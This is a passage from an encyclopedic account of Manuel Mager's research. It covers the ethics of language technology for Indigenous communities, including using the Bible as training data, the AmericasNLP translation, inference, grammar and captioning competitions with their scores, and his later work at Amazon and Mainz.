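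Mager and colleagues say that these results do not represent the general opinion of any community. The survey averaged fewer than two respondents per community. Even in a random sample of 22, 12 votes in favour would be compatible with true support of about 35 to 73 percent, and these respondents were volunteers. An activist with a public account was far more likely to take part than an elder who speaks only Mixe and does not go online. The survey is much better evidence that particular objections exist than of how common they are. A few respondents want sacred songs kept out of translators, which is enough to show that a developer should ask before including them.

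### Consultation, ownership and open data

Mager and colleagues recommend consulting a community before the work starts, then keeping its members involved and giving them credit. They cite the right to consultation under the International Labour Organization's 1989 convention on Indigenous and tribal peoples. One respondent gave a practical reason as well, that only members of the culture know how the language is used. In the survey, 85 percent of answers to the question on participation were in favor of projects that include community members. Only one answer made official permission a condition. Some communities require a permit from their governing body, while others have no central authority that could issue one.

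Researchers should also agree on ownership with participants before collecting anything, because copyright law can conflict with a community's view that knowledge belongs to all its members. One respondent complained that the community has trouble getting access to recordings held by academics and libraries. For commercial use, Mager and colleagues call for special agreements that cover money.

Mager and his co-authors also want the field to place more value on training Indigenous researchers and engineers, because respondents wanted to help build the technology as well as supply data for it. They cite the Mixe linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, who describes technology as *tequio*, or communal work.

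Several of these recommendations rest on data sovereignty, a community's right to control the data, knowledge and cultural expressions it creates. This is hard to combine with open data. Mager and colleagues want speakers to have access to whatever researchers collect and produce. Some respondents suggested Creative Commons licences, which allow the public to reuse a work on stated terms. But these licences treat a language's speakers the same as anyone else, and Mager and colleagues caution that they were not designed for Indigenous needs. The First Peoples' Cultural Council in Canada (FPCC, 2026) objects that companies such as Meta often publish AI models under open licences, which makes it easy for anyone to reuse language data that the companies acquired without proper consent.

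The 2016 proposal has a similar weakness. Free software lets a community choose what to translate, but it also lets anyone else translate a recording of a healer's song. One possible compromise is to publish the program, which cannot translate anything alone, and let the community decide who receives the texts and the trained model. Other researchers could then not easily check the results or build on the data. Mager and colleagues do not propose this division, though their advice to negotiate the licence for each project would allow it.

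### Whether the field needs rules

Mager and colleagues call their recommendations non-normative and decline to write a code of conduct. They follow Guillermo Meza Salcedo, who has written on research ethics from the standpoint of Indigenous thought, in arguing that a set of norms reduces a collective matter to one that individuals can settle. They also think that a code may be too complicated or may not suit a particular project, and that it can replace the discussion a project needs. Their concern is plausible, since a researcher who has completed a checklist may see no reason to speak to an assembly.

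However, they followed two existing codes in their own survey, one from the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies and one from the language-documentation programme DOBES, so they evidently find such documents useful. Some of their advice, such as the advice on the Bible, also works much like a rule.

A year earlier, in *Primum Non Nocere*, Schwartz (2022) had asked the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, to adopt a formal policy for all research on Indigenous languages. The policy would require researchers, at a minimum, to learn about colonial history and Indigenous ways of understanding the world, deliver something the community has requested, answer to the community's governing bodies, and do no harm. He thinks researchers should not engage at all if they cannot do good without doing harm.

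Mager and colleagues cite Schwartz's obligations approvingly, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to make them policy or recommendations. A professional body could make its members take a policy seriously, whereas researchers can ignore a recommendation without consequence. But Schwartz's version relies on governing bodies that can represent a language's speakers, and Mager and colleagues found that some communities have no central authority. Rules that suit a recognised tribal government in Alaska, where Schwartz has worked, may not suit speakers spread over many villages in Oaxaca.

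Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, questions the goal as well as the procedure. He had spent years building tools to record endangered languages, but while living and working in an Aboriginal community in northern Australia, he came to believe that treating languages as data alienates their speakers and may repeat the causes of language loss. He saw little evidence that 25 years of documentation projects had played a significant role in saving languages, and he noted that technologists do not systematically test whether their systems help. He recommends building relationships first and supporting plans the community has already made.

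Mager and colleagues agree with most of this but differ most clearly on translation. Bird advises technologists to start with "vehicular" languages, which people use outside their own community, because speakers already use these for most of what language technology offers. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), Bird also rejects the idea that languages differ mainly in how much data they have, and that the task is to bring the others up to the level of English.

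Bird would expect people to use a vehicular language, such as Spanish, in hospitals and government offices, but these are among the places where Mager's respondents wanted a translator for their own languages. Better Spanish technology does little for someone who speaks no Spanish. Asking a community what it wants, as Bird recommends, can therefore lead to a request for the kind of system he is wary of.

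### The Bible as training data

The Bible is often the largest translated text in an Indigenous language. Mager and colleagues recommend using it carefully and only after consultation. They advise projects without a close relationship to each community, such as those that cover hundreds of languages at once, to avoid it.

This would affect a great deal of research. In *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) searched the ACL's online archive for "bible" and got between 1,920 and 3,890 results, because the search tool's count varied each time. In a sample of 88 papers that mentioned the Bible, 48 percent dealt with at least one Indigenous language. Hutchinson names Mager and colleagues among the few who had touched on the ethics of using sacred texts, and extends the discussion to the translations' origins and their use in converting people.

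Ownership is also an issue with religious texts. Hutchinson describes how Masakhane, a grassroots African language-technology project, trained translation systems on text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website until it received legal advice in 2023 that this breached copyright. Masakhane then asked for permission, and the Witnesses refused.

*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), the paper on Meta's speech project, defends training on the New Testament. It reports a consultation with Christian ethicists and concludes that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for machine learning. It also reports little religious bias in the output of the project's speech recognition models. But consulting ethicists cannot establish whether speakers object because of what missionaries did in their communities, which was the question Mager and colleagues raised.

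In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) tested how much developers lose by leaving the Bible out of their training data. They worked with Guarani Mbya, a language of about 8,000 speakers in Brazil, and adapted a German–English translation model with Bible verses, with about 3,000 sentence pairs from a dictionary and stories, or with both.

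On everyday sentences, the Bible alone gave significantly worse results than the dictionary and stories. The paper's abstract reports a substantial gain from adding the Bible to the other material, but its introduction reports no change in quality, so it is unclear whether the addition helped. Among 300 outputs of the combined system, the team found 2 with clear biblical content and 12 with possible traces of it. They decided not to release the data or prototypes publicly.

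*On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested two models for Yucatec Maya with training data that ranged from no Bible text to only Bible text. Translation into Spanish generally got worse as the share of Bible text rose, although the output hardly shifted towards biblical Spanish. The thesis also surveyed 84 Yucatec Maya speakers, nearly four times as many people as Mager's study. They broadly supported machine translation but were concerned about data sovereignty and colonial training data. Their answers agree with the 2023 results, which makes it less likely that those results only reflected whom Mager and colleagues happened to reach.

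Speech recognition models have a similar weakness. In *Faithful Transcription*, models trained only on Bible recordings did very badly on everyday speech, though a two-stage method made good use of the recordings alongside other material. So leaving out the Bible may hurt performance less than its size suggests when some everyday text or speech is available. These experiments are less informative about languages with almost no other material.

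Some recent projects have adopted rules of this kind. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) excluded all religious texts and used only work whose authors had consented. *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026), which covers the Mayan language Q'eqchi', rejected web scraping on grounds of Indigenous data sovereignty. It used public dictionaries compiled by community linguists, and material from community partners who had explicitly allowed machine-learning research. However, its ethics statement mentions explicit permission only for the partners' material, and a linguist who publishes a dictionary has not necessarily agreed that others may train a model on it.

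## AmericasNLP, Amazon and Mainz, 2020 to 2026

Mager was still a doctoral student when he and six colleagues held the first AmericasNLP workshop on 11 June 2021. NLP stands for natural language processing, or computer work on human language. AmericasNLP (2021) lists him first among the organisers, ahead of Meza, Kann and Arturo Oncevay, who worked with him on the BPE experiments. The sixth workshop took place in San Diego in July 2026.

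In the preface to AmericasNLP's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Natural Language Processing for Indigenous Languages* (2023), the organisers say they want more research on Indigenous American languages, closer contact between the field and native speakers, and methods that work with little data, whether or not they use neural networks.

Even inside universities, computer scientists rarely have contact with language documentation. In AmericasNLP's *4th Workshop on Natural Language Processing for Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (2024), Luke Gessler and von der Wense checked 93 computer science departments at leading universities in five countries, including Mexico, Brazil and Colombia, and found none that offered a course on documenting languages. The linguist Emiliana Cruz Cruz, a native speaker of Chatino, described a related problem in a talk at the 2023 workshop. She said that twenty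 years of work on the Chatino languages of Oaxaca had produced seven doctoral theses, all in English, and that turning them into teaching material for speakers was slow.

Mager has been listed first among the organisers of every workshop that has proceedings. He also helped design the website. Other people do much of the work on the competitions. In 2025 the main organisers of the three competitions were Ona de Gibert, Robert Pugh and Ali Marashian, and Mager was the last of 22 authors on the paper reporting the results. Google sponsored the workshop in 2023 and 2025, and Amazon was a sponsor in 2024.

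### The translation competitions

The workshop runs competitions called shared tasks, in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on the same test data. The first was translation from Spanish into ten languages, including Wixarika, Nahuatl, Quechua and Guarani. Translators put the same set of sentences into all ten. The Wixarika version is in the variety spoken in Zoquipan.

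Mager was lead author of the report on the first results (Mager, Oncevay and colleagues, 2021) and second author of the 2023 report (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues). He was one of several co-authors of the next two reports, the 2024 findings (Ebrahimi, de Gibert and colleagues) and *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation* (de Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025).

| Year | Languages | Teams | Best results |
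|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 8 | 12.97 ChrF above the baseline on average |
| 2023 | 11 | 7 | 9.64 ChrF above the previous winner on average |
| 2024 | 11 | 6 | Above the baselines in 4 languages |
| 2025 | 13 | 3 | Above the baseline in 2 of 26 directions |

Progress slowed, but the table exaggerates the slowdown because the baselines, the systems that entrants try to beat, became much stronger. In 2021 the baseline was a system the organisers had trained on the competition's own data. In 2024 the baselines were two strong 2023 entries by teams from Sheffield and Helsinki. Results still improved for four languages: Chatino, Guarani, Quechua and Raramuri.

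The 2025 baseline followed the method of one of Sheffield's 2023 entries. The organisers took No Language Left Behind (NLLB), Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, and trained it further on all 13 languages at once. They also added translation into Spanish as a separate direction. The table gives ChrF++ scores for six of the languages, along with the best score any team achieved.

| Language | From Spanish: baseline | From Spanish: best team | Into Spanish: baseline | Into Spanish: best team |
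|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wixarika | 28.3 | 26.8 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Nahuatl | 22.4 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 25.6 |
| Raramuri | 16.0 | 13.9 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Quechua | 31.9 | 32.7 | 37.2 | 33.0 |
| Otomí | 12.8 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 18.2 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 25.8 | 19.5 | 47.8 | 38.0 |

A team from George Mason University achieved the only two scores above the baseline, for Quechua and Raramuri. It used a larger version of NLLB but trained it on each language separately. De Gibert and colleagues think the baseline did better because it learned from all the languages together. That is plausible, but the baseline also had additional training text, which could explain the difference too.

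The George Mason team also tried a large language model, GPT-4o-mini. For each sentence, they gave it dictionary translations of the words, two sample sentence pairs, a whole grammar book and a draft from their NLLB system. The average score for translation from Spanish fell from 21.95 with NLLB to 18.81 with GPT-4o-mini. The scores for translation into Spanish were almost equal, at 26.62 for NLLB and 26.41 for GPT-4o-mini. De Gibert and colleagues conclude that large language models can help when the output is Spanish, presumably because such models were trained on so much Spanish text. These averages show no overall gain, though an especially poor result for Chatino lowered the GPT-4o-mini figure.

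They also conclude that translation into Indigenous languages seems to have reached a plateau with the data now available. But only three teams took part, and only one covered every language, so the competition was a weak test of whether anyone could do better. There is some evidence that synthetic data can improve translation further. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) reports that adding it consistently raised ChrF++ scores for Guarani, Quechua and Aymara.

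The organisers say that the 2025 systems "are not production-ready" and that nobody should use them for real-world problems. They followed some of the advice in Mager's interview study, such as consulting speakers, and they paid translators more than the average teacher's salary in their countries. They still used the Bible as training data for some languages, including Awajun and Wayuunaiki, but they say they kept its use to a minimum and never tested on it.

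### How well the scores match speakers' judgements

All these results depend on ChrF or ChrF++, so in 2025 the organisers also held a competition for better scoring methods. Bilingual speakers rated translations into Guarani, Bribri and Nahuatl from 1 to 5 for meaning and for fluency. The organisers then used Pearson's correlation to measure how closely each automatic score followed the ratings, with 1 meaning a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 meaning none.

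| Scoring method | Guarani | Bribri | Nahuatl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ChrF++ | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Winning entry | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The winning method combined similarity in spelling, sound and meaning, and learned from the speakers' ratings how much weight to give each. ChrF++ was clearly better than BLEU on average, but it measured the quality of a single sentence only roughly, especially in Bribri. Averages over a whole test set are usually steadier, but speakers may not notice a difference of a point or two between systems. The test did not include Wixarika.

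### Inference and grammar exercises

The sentences for the 2021 competition came from XNLI, a collection designed for a different problem, natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "this house is black" contradicts "this house is white", while "this house is new" may or may not be true. A program that guesses at random will be right about a third of the time.

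Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2022) used the translated sentences to build AmericasNLI, an inference test in the same ten languages. Mager was second author. They wanted to know whether a multilingual model could do the task in languages that were not in its original training text. The model was XLM-R, and they tried three approaches:

| Approach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learn the task in another language and apply it directly | 38.48% |
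| Train on raw text in the Indigenous language first | 43.85% |
| Train on machine-translated examples of the task | 49.12% |

The first approach was barely better than guessing. The third worked best even though the translations were poor, so a translator that is too unreliable for people to use can still produce useful training data. The third approach still got about half the answers wrong.

In 2022 the organisers turned to speech. Machine Translate's *AmericasNLP 2* describes an online competition with separate evaluations for speech recognition, speech translation and text translation.

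Two years later they added a task for language teaching. A program receives a sentence and an instruction, such as making it negative or putting it in the past tense, and must produce the changed sentence for use in a grammar exercise. Chiruzzo, Denisov and colleagues (2024), with Mager as last author, reported on the first competition, which covered Bribri, Yucatec Maya and Guarani and drew seven teams.

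The 2025 edition added a variety of Nahuatl from the mountains of Puebla. One kind of change replaces specific objects with general ones, so that *nechinnextiliah*, "they show them to me", becomes *tetlanextiliah*, "they show things to people". The best systems got 63.9 percent of the sentences exactly right in Maya, 43.7 percent in Guarani, 41.3 percent in Bribri and 17.5 percent in Nahuatl. The scores for Maya and Guarani were higher than in 2024, but the score for Bribri had fallen from 54.2 percent.

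Most of the stronger entries used large language models, but the best entry for Nahuatl used hand-written rules, as Mager's first analyser did. Five of the 11 entries got no Nahuatl sentence right. Even in Maya, a fluent speaker would have to check every exercise before a class used it, though checking them may be quicker than writing them by hand.

### Captions for pictures

For 2026 the organisers replaced translation with a new task, writing captions in Indigenous languages for pictures of Indigenous cultures. AmericasNLP explains that communities trying to revive their languages need teaching material with cultural content, which is expensive to make. One sample caption, in Wixarika, describes a building called a *carretón*, which is made to store food such as maize but which people also live in. A program could accurately describe what such a building looks like without giving its name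 or use.

*Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight teams and 27 systems. Mager co-wrote the paper and was the first-named editor of the proceedings. The languages were Wixarika, Bribri, Guarani, Yucatec Maya and a variety of Nahuatl from Veracruz. The organisers ranked the entries by ChrF++, and human judges then rated the best ones. The judges could understand the strongest systems' captions, but the captions lacked detail and, more importantly, cultural grounding. Bui and colleagues call the task largely unsolved.

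The overall winner came from the University of Florida. Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, explain that existing models could not caption pictures directly in these languages, so they went through Spanish:

1. A model that can process images, from the Qwen family, writes a short caption in Spanish.
2. A search program looks for similar Spanish sentences in a parallel corpus, giving more weight to rare words that match.
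3. The team puts these sentences and their translations into a prompt, together with some real captions from the competition's development data.
4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translates the Spanish caption, using the examples as a guide to vocabulary and style.

For Wixarika, the prompt contained 40 sentence pairs and 20 captions. The system scored 17.58 ChrF++ on the test, only about 4 percent above the organisers' baseline, whereas for Bribri and Nahuatl it more than doubled the baseline's score. Dhawan and colleagues blame the Wixarika corpus, which is mostly narrative or literary and so offers poor examples for describing a photograph. Judging by its 8,966 sentence pairs, it is almost certainly the fairy-tale corpus that Mager's group assembled.

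Their trials on the development data support this explanation. Adding the 20 captions to the prompt raised the Wixarika score from 16.6 to 19.0, but doubling the number of retrieved sentence pairs then lowered it to 17.1. Glossaries of Wixarika cultural objects did not help. Dhawan and colleagues expect even a small parallel corpus of captions to help more than further changes to the prompt.

However, the development scores could be misleading. For Guarani, the system scored 48.2 on the development data but only 23.1 on the test. Dhawan and colleagues warn that taking example captions from the same small collection can inflate the score. For Bribri, they raised the score from 11.5 to 17.0 just by changing how the computer stored accented letters. The letters looked the same on the screen, but ChrF++ had counted them as different.

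Dhawan (2026) reports in *Team Gators Wins the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task* that the Florida team won the judges' ranking on total points, although it placed second in all five languages. Lara and Raval (2026) report in *From Machine Translation to Image Captioning* that their entry using GPT-5.5, with no extra training, came first for Maya. At the 2023 workshop, David Stap and Ali Araabi had presented *ChatGPT is not a good indigenous translator*. The Maya result suggests that general-purpose models have become much more useful for at least one of these languages, but Maya has far more speakers than Wixarika.

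In *Culturally Grounded Image Captioning in Indigenous Languages with Vision-Language Models*, Bueno and Garg (2026) compared captioning images directly in Indigenous languages with captioning them in Spanish and then translating. Going through Spanish still worked better with the data available, but it has a weakness that Mager and his colleagues had identified in 2018. The Spanish caption may lack information that the Wixarika sentence needs to express, and the translation system has no access to the picture.

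### Work with IBM, Amazon and Mainz

Mager has also worked on problems unrelated to Indigenous languages. He was lead author of *GPT-too*, a paper with researchers at IBM on generating English sentences from graphs that represent their meaning (Mager, Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues, 2020). In the graph for "the boy wants to go", "want" links to the boy and to "go", and "go" also links to the boy. The team used a pre-trained language model to write candidate sentences, then preferred those that a second program could turn back into something close to the original graph. This method beat all earlier ones on a standard English dataset.

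By July 2023, seven months before his doctoral examination, Mager was at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon's cloud business, according to the workshop's proceedings. The 2024 proceedings also list him at Amazon. The report on the 2025 competitions lists him at both Amazon and Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, where von der Wense also works. According to a footnote, the research was independent of his employment at Amazon. The call for papers for AmericasNLP's *6th Workshop on NLP for Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, held in 2026, lists him only at Mainz. INAH's bulletin that September gave his affiliation as the Universidad Iberoamericana instead.

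Mager co-authored two papers on large language models with Amazon colleagues, but was not the lead author of either. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025) studied how to tell when a model is unsure. A common method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat agreement among its answers as confidence. But a model can repeat a wrong answer consistently and still answer correctly when the question is worded differently. Their method therefore gives different versions of a question to several agents running the same model, lets them interact, and measures how much their answers vary. It detected false answers better than methods based on repeating one question.

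Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to adjust a model's behaviour without retraining it each time. They compute an "alignment vector", the difference between the parameters of a model trained towards some preference and those of the original model. If θ stands for the original parameters, the adjusted model is

θ′ = θ + λ(θ_trained − θ)

A λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, a λ of 1 gives the trained version, and values in between give intermediate behaviour. They tested three levels of response in medicine, law and finance. The method halved the cost of running the model compared with written instructions, and adjusting several fields at once was 12 times faster than retraining.

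One of the Mainz projects is closer to Mager's earlier work. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 2,351 words in Meenzerisch, the dying dialect of Mainz and its carnival. They asked large language models to define the words in Standard German, and the best model got 6.27 percent right. When the models had to produce the dialect word from its definition, the best result was 1.51 percent. Giving the models examples or rules drawn from the data helped, but accuracy stayed below 10 percent. Evidently, these models can perform very poorly on a dialect even when they handle a closely related language well.

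In the other project, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), again including Mager, asked whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the user's culture. They surveyed 356 professionals in medicine, NLP and anthropology in Germany, Spain and the United States. The anthropologists consistently favoured adaptation. The other two groups were divided, and American medical professionals differed noticeably from European ones. Language models told to answer as members of these professions did not reproduce the split, overestimating how many medical and NLP professionals wanted the same answer in every language.
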